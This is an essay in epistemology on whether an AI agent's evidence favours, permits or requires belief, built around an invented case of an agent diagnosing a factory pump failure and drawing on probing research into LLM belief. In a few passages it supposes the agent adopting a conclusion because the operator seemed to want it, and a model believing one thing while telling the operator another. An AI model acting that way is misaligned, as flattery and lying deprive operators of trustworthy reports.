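# Whether an AI system's evidence gives it positive reason to adopt a belief

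## What the question asks and what has to be judged

Philosophers disagree about what evidence does for a belief. Many have assumed that evidence for a proposition counts in favour of believing it. Others hold that it only rules out believing the contrary, leaving a thinker free to believe the proposition or to have no view on it. The dispute was originally about human believers, but it extends to AI systems because some of them now read documents, draw conclusions and act on those conclusions, and people readily describe these systems as believing things on evidence.

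In an invented case, a factory asks an AI agent, a language model with access to files and software tools, to find out why a water pump failed. The agent reads the maintenance records, which show a leak alarm at the pump's seal at 02:10 and an overheating alarm at its bearing at 02:40. This suggests proposition P, that the seal failed first. The evidence for P is only partial, because the bearing's temperature sensor was offline until 02:30 and a technician had noted a noisy bearing the week before. The agent also has conclusive evidence for proposition Q, that the records have an even number of entries, because the file's index lists 412 entries and the agent's own count agrees. Nothing the agent does depends on Q.

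We have to judge whether the agent has a reason to believe P and whether it has a reason to believe Q. The evidence for Q is much better than the evidence for P. If evidence by itself favours belief, the agent has a stronger reason to believe Q, which is odd because somebody needs to know about P and nobody needs to know about Q. If it doesn't, something else has to explain why the leak alarm gives the agent a reason to believe P.

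### Reasons, requirements and permissions

Evidence is whatever indicates that a proposition is true or false. The leak alarm is evidence for P, and the technician's note is evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes, as most philosophers now do, between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. If a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, that may be a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and that benefit is then her motivating reason. The leak alarm might likewise favour believing P, while the pump agent settles on P because the operator's message hinted at the answer the operator wanted. Whether evidence gives a system positive reason to believe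 something is a question about normative reasons.

One normative reason can outweigh another. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell the joke, but its being funny is still a reason to tell it. Philosophers call a reason that can be outweighed in this way pro tanto. If neither reason outweighs the other, one may tell the joke, but it is not true that one ought to.

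A requirement is a demand, and an epistemic requirement is a demand to hold, or not to hold, a given belief. Something is permitted when there is no demand against it. A reason counts for or against something, but can be outweighed. The difference between a permission and a reason is easy to miss and matters a good deal here. As Steglich-Petersen points out in *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, countless things are permissible for a person at any moment, and the fact that they are permissible gives the person no reason to do them.

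The reasons at issue are also epistemic, meaning that they bear on whether the proposition is true. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) describe Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. If she came to believe it, her behaviour would end the marriage, and she would be better off if the marriage lasted. On their account, Sally epistemically ought to believe it and prudentially ought to refrain from believing it. Similarly, if a finding against the seal would cost the factory a warranty claim, that might be a practical reason to keep the agent from believing P, but it has no bearing on which part failed first.

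Philosophers disagree about whose information determines an agent's reasons. A photograph of the torn seal may sit in a folder the agent has never opened. An adviser who had seen it would tell the agent to believe P, and some would say the photograph already gives the agent a reason to do so. Others say an agent's reasons depend on its own perspective. The question about AI systems concerns evidence the system holds, so the unopened photograph does not yet count.

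A belief is based on a reason when someone holds the belief because of that reason. Feldman and Conee illustrate the importance of basing with Alfred, who has justified premises from which a conclusion plainly follows, but who believes the conclusion because he likes the sound of the sentence. They count his belief as justified, since he has the evidence, but also as defective, since he does not use it. They call a belief without that defect well-founded. A well-founded belief must fit the believer's evidence, and the believer must base it on some part of that evidence which it fits. The believer must also have no wider body of evidence that the belief fails to fit. So if the note about the noisy bearing undermines the case for P, the pump agent's belief in P is not well-founded when the agent bases it on the leak alarm and ignores the bearing.

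There is no settled account of what it means to base a belief on evidence. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, an essay on evidentialism, some theories require a second-order belief connecting the evidence to the belief, while others require only that the reasons cause the belief.

### Forbidding, permitting and favouring

"The evidence supports P" can mean at least three things about what the agent should do with P. Written for any proposition p, they are:

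- Prohibition: if a believer has adequate evidence for p, the believer may not believe that p is false.
- Permission: if a believer has adequate evidence for p, the believer may believe p.
- Favouring: a believer's evidence for p counts in favour of the believer's believing p.

Only Favouring gives the agent a positive reason to believe. Prohibition gives at most a reason against a different belief.

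Steglich-Petersen discusses a principle that implies both Permission and Prohibition: believing p is permissible if and only if the believer has adequate evidence for p. The "if" half is Permission. The "only if" half yields Prohibition because nobody has adequate evidence for both p and its negation at the same time. A believer with adequate evidence for p therefore lacks adequate evidence for the negation, and so is not permitted to believe the negation. This derivation doesn't use Favouring, and one can accept the whole principle while denying Favouring.

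The difference matters in practice when an agent fails to form a belief. *You Ought to Have Known* (Ichikawa 2022) distinguishes two kinds of mistake, believing things one shouldn't and failing to believe things one should. Suppose the technician's note turns out to concern another pump, and a backup sensor shows that the bearing was cool until 02:35. The evidence for P is now strong. An agent that concludes that the bearing failed first makes the kind of mistake Prohibition covers. But an agent that reads all the evidence and forms no view about P violates neither Prohibition nor Permission. One needs Favouring or something stronger to say that its evidence gave it a reason to believe P.

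It is tempting to read the three claims as steps on one ladder, with Favouring above Permission. This is wrong, and the original pump case shows why. Before the new information came in, the evidence for P may well have been too weak to make outright belief permissible. It could still have counted in favour of believing P, just as a joke's being funny counts in favour of telling it when one ought not to. With Q the position may be reversed. The agent may certainly believe Q, as far as the evidence goes, and whether anything favours its doing so is exactly what the dispute is about. (The rider "as far as the evidence goes" is Steglich-Petersen's, and it is needed. An agent that spent its computing budget on forming beliefs about the parity of every file it opened would be open to criticism, though not for lack of evidence.)

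A requirement to believe would be stronger still. Nelson, in *We Have No Positive Epistemic Duties*, denies that evidence ever creates one, while McGrath (2025), in *We have positive epistemic duties*, defends such duties. But a consideration can favour a belief without requiring it, so showing that there are no duties to believe would not by itself refute Favouring.

### What evidentialism leaves open

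Evidentialism seems to settle the question. In Feldman and Conee's formulation, EJ, an attitude D toward a proposition p is epistemically justified for a subject S at a time t if and only if D toward p fits the evidence S has at t. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment. Someone who looks at a green lawn in daylight has evidence that fits believing that something green is there. Our experience of sugar fits disbelieving that it is sour. Our evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is even fits suspending judgment, because it makes an odd number just as likely.

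Like Q, the duck example is about evenness and matters to almost nobody. But the evidence about the ducks is balanced, while the evidence about the 412 entries is conclusive, so belief is the attitude that fits the agent's evidence about Q. The attitude that fits its evidence about P is less clear. Feldman and Conee allow that belief may come in strengths, in which case a greater preponderance of evidence fits a stronger attitude. The agent's evidence for P might then fit a credence, or degree of belief, of about 0.7, where 1 is certainty.

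None of this shows whether the agent has a reason to believe anything. Feldman and Conee write that "EJ does not instruct anyone to believe anything"; it only states a condition for being justified. They do think that a person epistemically ought to have the attitudes that fit the evidence, but they add this as a further thesis, that being obligatory and being justified are equivalent.

Other evidentialists can drop that thesis and keep EJ, as McGrath (2025) does in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*. On his view, justification depends only on the evidence a subject has, but an obligation to hold the fitting attitude also depends on whether the subject is motivated or obliged to figure out the corresponding question. If the equivalence is added to EJ, the agent ought to believe Q, that the number of entries is even. On McGrath's view, a belief in Q would be just as justified, but the agent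 has no obligation to form it because it neither cares nor needs to care whether the number is even. Both positions include EJ, so accepting EJ doesn't settle which is correct.

Even Prohibition does not follow from EJ alone. Feldman and Conee consider a scientist who is ill. Believing, against his evidence, that he will recover may help him recover and continue his research. The belief is unjustified according to EJ, but they say EJ does not imply that he should not adopt it for the sake of the knowledge his research would bring. One needs an added premise to get from "unjustified" to "forbidden", and another to get from "justified" to "permitted" or "favoured".

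As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the evidentialist thesis, only one attitude toward a proposition is justified. Even if belief is the only attitude that fits the evidence about Q, the agent need not believe Q, because it may have no attitude toward Q at all. Suspending judgment is an attitude, so an agent that considered Q, knew of the 412 entries and still suspended judgment would fall short by evidentialist standards. An agent that never raises the question has not suspended judgment. Steglich-Petersen similarly separates his topic, whether evidence demands that one take any attitude in the first place, from the debate over whether a body of evidence can allow several rational attitudes.

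Such standards can be applied to an AI system's beliefs even if the system cannot choose them. People do not choose most of their beliefs either. Feldman and Conee describe a person who involuntarily believes that the lights are on because he sees that they are, and a paranoid man who involuntarily believes, with no evidence, that someone is spying on him. Only the belief about the lights is justified, though neither man deserves praise or blame for his belief.

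### Two things called transmission

Philosophers use "transmission" for two largely unrelated processes. One of them, instrumental transmission, passes a reason from an end to the means to it. In *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper adopt the philosopher Niko Kolodny's principle that a reason to pursue an aim gives a reason to perform any act that has some probability of helping to bring the aim about without being superfluous. The strength of the reason to act depends on the strength of the reason for the aim and on that probability. For example, the factory's need to know why the pump failed is a reason to settle the question, and believing what the records support is likely to settle it. Epistemic instrumentalists, who hold that evidence gives a reason to believe only because believing on evidence serves some aim, explain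 the agent's reason to believe P in this way.

Warrant transmission occurs when someone gains justification for a conclusion by inferring it from justified premises. Most writers on the subject use "warrant" to mean some kind of epistemic justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant*. Suppose an AI agent is justified in believing that there are 412 entries and that 412 is even. By inference, it gains justification for believing that the number of entries is even. Circularity can block transmission. Suppose the agent reads in the log that the seal leaked at 02:10 and infers that the log's clock was right about the leak. Its justification for the premise already relied on the clock, so the inference gives it no further reason to trust the clock.

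The agent's justification extends to Q, but the agent has no goal that could give it a reason to form the belief that Q. So having justification for a proposition doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to form a belief in it.

### How a language model is trained

If reasons to believe depend on aims, it matters where an AI system's aims come from, and training is the obvious candidate. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they run a very large body of text through a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the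 actual token. It is about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the error, and repeats this across the whole body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights further. They may train the model on sample answers, or let it produce answers, score them, and shift the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called reward, may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The training objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises, whether prediction error or reward. When the pump agent later reads the maintenance records, they enter as text in its input, which changes what the model produces but does not normally change its weights.

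### The judgments in order

An assessor of a real system must first judge whether it has beliefs, because if the pump agent has none, there is nothing for its evidence to favour. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, treat a belief as an attitude in which an agent, human or artificial, takes a proposition to be true, and they accept the term "belief-like states" if current systems lack real beliefs. The assessor must then judge what evidence the agent holds, as opposed to what lies in unopened folders, and how far that evidence supports P.

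The next judgment is whether evidence of that quality requires the agent to believe P, favours believing it, or merely permits it. If evidence does sometimes favour belief, we must also judge whether it does so only where believing serves an aim. If no aim is needed, the agent has a reason to believe Q as well as P; if one is needed, the answers for P and Q differ. We must then separately judge whose aim, if anyone's, can give the agent a reason of its own. The agent's training objective concerned predicted text and rewarded answers, its instructions came from an operator, and the need to know about the pump is primarily the factory's.

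Basing comes last because it requires both a belief and a reason to base it on. The agent may have good evidence for P, and good reason to believe it, but still have settled on P because the operator seemed to want that answer.

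## Does the system have states that count as beliefs?

After reading the maintenance records, the pump agent tells the operator that the seal failed first. That message doesn't show that the agent believes the seal failed first. The log also carries information, such as that the seal leaked at 02:10, and nobody thinks the log believes anything. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make the same point with animal tracks. A person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but it would be a mistake to think the snow knows about it.

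Philosophers disagree about what a state needs, besides carrying information, to count as a belief. Some look inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false. Others look at what the system is disposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues ask what the state is supposed to get right. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the choice of test matters.

### Looking inside the network

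As a language model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list at each of many layers. Researchers call these temporary numbers activations. A probe is a separate, usually simple program that researchers train to infer some fact from the activations without seeing the text.

In the best-known case, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) reports that probes could identify from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone would not show that the model represents the board, because a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the position from them. So the researchers edited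 the activations to correspond to a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to match it.

Goldstein and Levinstein list five conditions that philosophers have set for mental representation. The internal states should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. For example, as evidence of mirrored structure, they cite work showing that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that partly matches human judgments of which colours are similar. They also report contrary results. Some researchers think a model that plays Othello picks its moves using thousands of narrow rules, which looks less like reasoning from a representation of the board. The conditions also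 come in degrees, so even a robot vacuum cleaner may satisfy some of them a little.

A system can represent something without believing it, as we do when we imagine things. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for a representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or gives it a level of confidence, and whose output the model then uses to work out what to write. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly here. We can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and see which they choose. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But we can read and alter every number in the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a state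 must meet to count as belief-like, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too. We ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain its successes, and mostly false beliefs would not explain them. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the tags be reasonable given the model's evidence, because anyone who controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into terrible beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain success. Individual beliefs can still be false. If someone forged the pump log, the agent might falsely believe that the seal failed first, provided that tags of the same kind are generally right about matters like where Paris is.

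Accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth. Azaria and Mitchell selected probes only by accuracy, and the probes did very well on their test sentences, none of which contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein, in earlier work, added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

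A second condition, coherence, requires the tags to fit together. If the model tags "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also tag "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation as false. The tags must also extend to logical combinations of sentences. One can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. But properties other than truth are also coherent, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "believed by most Westerners". In the pump case, a tag that meant "the operator thinks so" would pass the test as long as the operator's opinions were consistent.

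Uniformity requires the same representation across different subjects. If we picture a model's activations as points in a space, those for true sentences might lie further along some direction than those for false ones. Uniformity requires that direction to be the same whether the sentences concern cities, numbers or pumps. We could then read off beliefs in a domain where we have no list of right answers, as with P. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model that represented truth differently for different kinds of statements might have beliefs in some sense, but it would not have a single belief-like representation.

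The last condition is that the model uses the tags the way beliefs are used. Researchers can test this by asking a model whether it is true that Paris is in France, altering the activations that supposedly mark the sentence as true, and seeing whether the answer gets worse. This is harder to do for belief than for grammar. If we change the representation of a word from plural to singular, we know which verb form should follow, but what someone does with a belief depends on what else they want. A liar benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest person does, but may use them to give false answers.

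Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that successive layers add to) and on single attention heads (the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones). Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence that the models use those directions. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take them to support ascribing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, on which a state is a belief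 because of the role it plays.

This is considerably better evidence than the earlier probes provided, and it weakens the case against uniformity. But the coherence is only moderate, so it is still hard to tell whether the pump agent believes P in particular. If the agent tags "the seal failed before the bearing" as true but is undecided about the equivalent "the bearing failed after the seal", there may be no good answer. A probe that learns from many domains has been fitted to all of them, so it would be stronger evidence if a probe worked in a domain it had never been trained on.

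### What the system is disposed to do

Some philosophers think this search through the network is irrelevant. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how they would act, and not on their brain states or underlying architecture. His version counts conscious experience as part of the surface, along with behaviour. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed, among other things, to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for owning a pair. He compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which consists in acting and reacting in certain ways, even though the brain explains why someone does so.

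Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible, but which recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees and would buy them only as a joke. Most of us would say it believes the dungarees are hideous. He also argues on practical grounds that we want to know what people believe because we care about what they will do, feel and infer, and that we usually care about the underlying machinery only insofar as it supports those things. Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a scientific account of belief should describe that machinery. Schwitzgebel thinks this would give us a science of human or mammalian belief, which is too narrow if we want to ask about aliens or AI systems.

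If he is right, a model could have beliefs without a uniform direction of truth, and would lack them if it answered erratically, even if it had a perfect one. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They defend their conditions as useful for language models, whose behaviour is limited and whose internals researchers can access well.

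Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of belief, so on his view a system without it would be at best an in-between case of a believer. We may not find out soon which systems are conscious, so he introduces "belief*", which requires the behavioural dispositions but not the experiences. To believe* P, the pump agent should say that the seal failed first whenever someone asks, and often bring this up when it is relevant, for example when the operator wants to know which part to inspect. It should rarely deny P or claim not to know, and it should draw the obvious conclusions, such as that the bearing was not the first part to fail. All this should be fairly stable unless the agent gets new evidence against P.

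The last clause makes some responsiveness to evidence part of belief* itself, but only for giving a belief* up. The conditions don't require a system to form a belief* when it reads good evidence for something, so an agent could have many beliefs* and still draw no conclusion from the pump records.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models did not generally meet the conditions. He asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron's atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 went back and forth on whether waffles are better than eggs. On widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he found models stable enough that they probably had the belief*. Newer models have replaced both of these, so his examples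 are more useful for showing how to run the test than for predicting how a current system would do. The test would be easy to run on the pump agent. If the agent blames the seal when the operator suspects the seal, and the bearing when the operator suspects the bearing, it has no belief* about which failed first.

Goldstein and Levinstein also ask about dispositions and put more weight on action. They consider interpretationism, which says that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and best explained by ascribing them. On this view, a system can't have one without the other. In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's formulation, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. The pump agent would therefore need something like desires to have beliefs.

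Goldstein and Levinstein aren't very troubled by the worry that language models can't do much except produce text, because a person whose whole life took place in text could surely have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that the agent believes something about the code and wants to meet the user's specification. The pump agent behaves similarly when it opens the log, notices that a temperature sensor was offline and looks for a backup.

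They think three things complicate this picture. Users set an agent's goals through a prompt. Each session starts afresh, so no lasting set of beliefs builds up. And the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued that the training meant to make models well behaved produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, which may leave an agent with a patchwork of competing dispositions and no coherent set of desires. The first does not seem decisive, since an engineer whose manager tells her to find out why a pump failed still has beliefs about the pump. The second matters little for P, which the agent only needs to believe until it finishes the job, but the patchwork is a more serious problem.

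A closely related problem, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as potentially the most serious threat, is that small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, in which case our question is about that agent and not the model. Or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The variation would then be evidence that the model sometimes lies, and the pump agent might believe that the seal failed first while telling the operator that the bearing did. These replies have very different consequences, and they think we need more research on how stable models are when prompts change. They conclude that there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that the evidence on dispositions to act is inconclusive.

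### What the state is supposed to get right

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that a language model's internal states represent the world. They argue that this still leaves a reason to deny that the states are beliefs. The reason has to do with standards of correctness. A standard of correctness is the condition a state must meet not to be defective as the kind of state it is. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, nothing is wrong with my imagining just because I'm not. If I believe it, my belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes me more confident in the kitchen. Applied to a model that has only been through pre-training, the argument runs as follows:

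1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness.
2. Pre-training adjusts a model to assign probabilities to the next token that match its training text, so this is what the model as a whole is supposed to do.
3. The model's internal states are supposed to help it do this, and they are defective only if they contribute to the wrong probabilities.
4. So their standard of correctness is how well they help to capture the text, and not whether what they represent is true.
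5. So none of them are beliefs.

One might reply that the best way to predict text about the world is to build an accurate model of the world. Hofweber and colleagues agree that this may well happen, but they don't think it helps. Suppose that seals usually fail first, but technicians habitually blame bearings, and so do most of the maintenance reports in the training text. A state that represented bearings as usually failing first would be false, but it would make the system better at predicting the reports. Nothing would be wrong with that state by the standard that pre-training sets, because falsity alone does not make a representation defective by that standard.

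Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that language models don't know anything because they only predict sequences. They say it confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Humans are partly the product of a process that maximises genetic fitness, yet we track the truth in at least some domains. This doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a pre-trained model may track the truth as a means to prediction but deny that this makes truth the standard.

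But the comparison with evolution causes trouble for step 3. If the goal of the process that shaped a system set the standard for each of its parts, a false human belief that helped someone have more children would not be defective. We think it would be, so either something besides natural selection gives human beliefs their standard, or a part can have a standard of its own. Parts of machines certainly can. A factory runs its pump to make money, but the pump's seal is there to keep the water in, and a leaking seal is defective even when the leak costs nothing. In the same way, a state inside a pre-trained model might have the function of matching the world, even though the model's overall task is to predict text. The argument therefore needs a premise about how the function of a whole fixes the functions of its parts, and it isn't obvious that any such premise is true. Hofweber and colleagues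 themselves say it is unclear exactly what gives a state truth as its standard.

Even if the argument works, it is not meant to apply to all language models. On this account, a model's states could become beliefs in three ways. The first is fine-tuning with human feedback. Raters may reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, but if they also reward them for being true, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness. The second is perceptual grounding, as when a camera feeds images to a model and its states respond to what the camera picks up. A model trained on pictures from comic books would not qualify, because those pictures are not connected to the world in the right way. The third is pre-training on text that developers selected for being true. Text that just happened to be mostly true would not be enough, because whether a state is a belief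 depends on what it is for.

The pump agent has been fine-tuned, and an actual leak and an actual rise in temperature set off the alarms it reads as text. So there is a fair case that some of its states are beliefs by this test, though they would not be entirely ordinary ones. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model is still under pressure to match its original training text, which is full of contradictions. If the pump agent holds inconsistent views about bearings, it may be falling short as a believer, or it may be doing what pre-training shaped it to do. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control.

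### Truth, or what people take to be true

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is a flawed source of truthfulness, because raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If the people who rated the pump agent's practice answers shared the technicians' prejudice against bearings, they will have rewarded answers that blamed bearings, whether or not those answers were true. One could then say that the standard for the agent's states is agreement with the raters rather than truth.

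Hofweber and colleagues observe that similar problems arise for human minds, since perception too may connect us only to how the world appears. We don't usually conclude that people have no beliefs, so an indirect connection to truth can't be enough to rule belief out. It seems more promising to ask how the raters judged answers. If they checked answers against a reliable record, their ratings depended on the truth, though imperfectly. But if they rewarded whatever sounded confident, it is hard to see how truth could have become a standard for the raters or the system.

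*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) raises a more radical doubt about what a model's states represent. It starts from teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function, and its function depends on what it was selected for. Goldstein and Levinstein think these theories favour the view that language models represent the world. Training selects weights that reduce error much as evolution selects traits that increase fitness, and tracking features of the world is one way to reduce error in predicting text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disputes that this is the right kind of selection history. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning changes this but directs the states towards the beliefs people express in text and in their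 ratings of outputs.

Both sides accept that training is a kind of selection, but they disagree about how to describe what it selects for. This is an old problem for teleosemantics. Small, dark, moving objects set off a perceptual state in toads, and evolution favoured that state because it helped toads catch flies. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the state represents such objects rather than flies. By the same reasoning, a state that certain patterns of words set off in a language model may represent only those patterns, however useful their connection to the world has been. I don't think this settles the matter, since other versions of teleosemantics give more weight to the state's role in catching flies.

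If the pump agent's states are about human beliefs, its state about the pump means something closer to "people who know pumps would say that the seal failed first" than to P. The leak alarm is evidence for both, but in a trade where everyone wrongly blames bearings, the records might support P while the best prediction is that experts would blame the bearing. An assessor who accepted this account would therefore have to ask what the agent's evidence shows about expert opinion as well as about the pump. The agent could still be good at its job. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* itself argues that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned.

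Both worries concern training on what people write and approve of, but developers also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. When a model's code has to pass a test, it can fail even if a rater is sure it works. A developer could also train a pump agent on simulated breakdowns and reward it only when it names the part that failed first in the simulation. The beliefs of the people who designed the simulation would still have some influence, but a state that survived such training would have done so because it got the order of failures right. For a system with that history, truth is a much more plausible standard of correctness than agreement with raters.

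### Whether a language model can be subject to a norm

Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues that on some commonly accepted views about belief, language models can't have beliefs because of how they are structured. She distinguishes three types of view. Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of belief. Others, whom she calls mere constitutivists, allow that there is a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. An example would be someone who thinks that "believe only what is true" tells us what counts as a belief, much as the rule that bishops move diagonally tells us what counts as a bishop. Normativists think that the norm is something stronger than this. Hernandez Flowerman argues that language models have neither beliefs nor intentions if either the mere constitutivists or the normativists are right. (Whether a norm of belief has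 any real authority over a believer is a further question, and it arises for humans as well.)

Her argument doesn't affect Schwitzgebel's belief*, because a system can have all the dispositions that belief* requires whether or not any norm applies to them. The mere constitutivist version is also open to challenge from Hofweber and colleagues. If the norm is just a standard of correctness, a state can have it without the system understanding or caring about it, and they describe several ways training could supply it. Fine-tuning could do so without changing the model's architecture. To rule this out, one would need a reason to think that states in a network with that architecture can never acquire truth as their standard, however developers train it.

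Normativism is harder to answer, because on this view it's natural to think that believers must be able to live up to the norm. The best available reply comes from Goldstein and Levinstein's discussion of a similar argument by the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton holds that a person believes something only if they are obliged to revise that belief when faced with strong counter-evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they can't. So anything that can't revise its states in response to evidence has no beliefs. This seems to count against language models having beliefs, because their weights normally stay fixed after training.

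Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from their input. They cite an experiment in which Xie and colleagues compared GPT-2, an early language model, with an ideal reasoner that updates by the rules of probability. As the researchers added examples to the prompt, GPT-2's answers quickly improved, much as the ideal reasoner's would. A model loses what it has learned this way when the session ends, but people forget things too. The reply applies better to some of a model's states than to others. The pump agent's view about P depends on the records in its input, and might well change if someone showed it that the leak alarm was faulty. Its general picture of how pumps work is stored in its weights, which don't change. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that Helton's argument may exclude such stored states from counting as beliefs. Also, the ability to respond to evidence does not establish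 an obligation to do so, so a normativist can still ask why a language model would be subject to any obligation at all.

### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief", which lets us discuss the pump agent without first resolving all of this. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way interpretationists define belief, but as a stipulation about a new term rather than a theory of what belief is. So the pump agent quasi-believes P if its behaviour makes sense as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists will say that this is just believing P, and others can disagree and still use the term. Congdon's example is Claude, which seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important.

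Quasi-belief is more neutral than belief*. Schwitzgebel designed belief* to set aside consciousness, and his conditions specify how consistent a system must be. Quasi-belief sets aside every dispute about what belief is, including whether it needs an internal representation or has truth as its standard. Quasi-belief still requires some consistency, because an agent whose account of the breakdown changed with every rewording of the question would be hard to interpret as believing any one thing about it.

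Some of the later judgments don't depend on whether the agent has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Whether the leak alarm makes P more likely depends on how the alarm relates to the pump, and we can ask how well a quasi-belief fits the records the agent has read. We can also test whether the agent quasi-believes P because of the leak alarm, for instance by removing the alarm from its input and seeing what changes. This tests the causal part of basing, but not the further belief about the evidence that some accounts of basing require.

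Judgments about reasons are more difficult, because a quasi-belief can fit the evidence even if the evidence is not a reason for anyone. If we only know that the agent has quasi-beliefs, we can say what its evidence would favour if they were beliefs, and that the factory has a reason to want an agent whose quasi-beliefs fit the records. An argument that evidence favours belief because belief by its nature aims at truth would not carry over, since the definition of quasi-belief does not include truth as a standard. Arguments that appeal to the agent's aims do somewhat better. We can ask what the agent quasi-desires, but we would then have to show that a quasi-desire can give it a reason.

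## What evidence does the system hold, and what does it support?

An assessor has to work out what evidence the pump agent has, whether the agent believes P or only quasi-believes it. The operator's message and whatever the agent has read from the log or its tools are in its context window, the text that a model can process at one time. The agent may also have stored notes, files it wrote in earlier sessions and would have to open again. Its weights also hold a lot of information from training, such as how pumps work, but not as sentences that anyone could look up.

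### Having evidence

The photograph in the unopened folder is evidence about the pump, but the agent doesn't have it yet. Merely believing what the photograph shows wouldn't give the agent that evidence. Beddor shows in *Prospects for Evidentialism* that if it did, justification would be too easy to get. Clarence believes, for no good reason, that he will be president one day. If believing this made it part of his evidence, his evidence would entail that he will be president, and he would be justified in believing it after all. An AI agent can easily treat its own conclusions as evidence in the same way, because what it writes becomes part of what it reads. If the pump agent writes "the seal failed first" early in its working, that sentence stays in its context next to the log. The sentence is evidence that the agent drew this conclusion earlier, but it adds no support beyond the leak alarm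 that led to the conclusion. Evidentialists can't solve the problem by saying that we have as evidence only what we are justified in believing, because they want to use evidence to explain justification.

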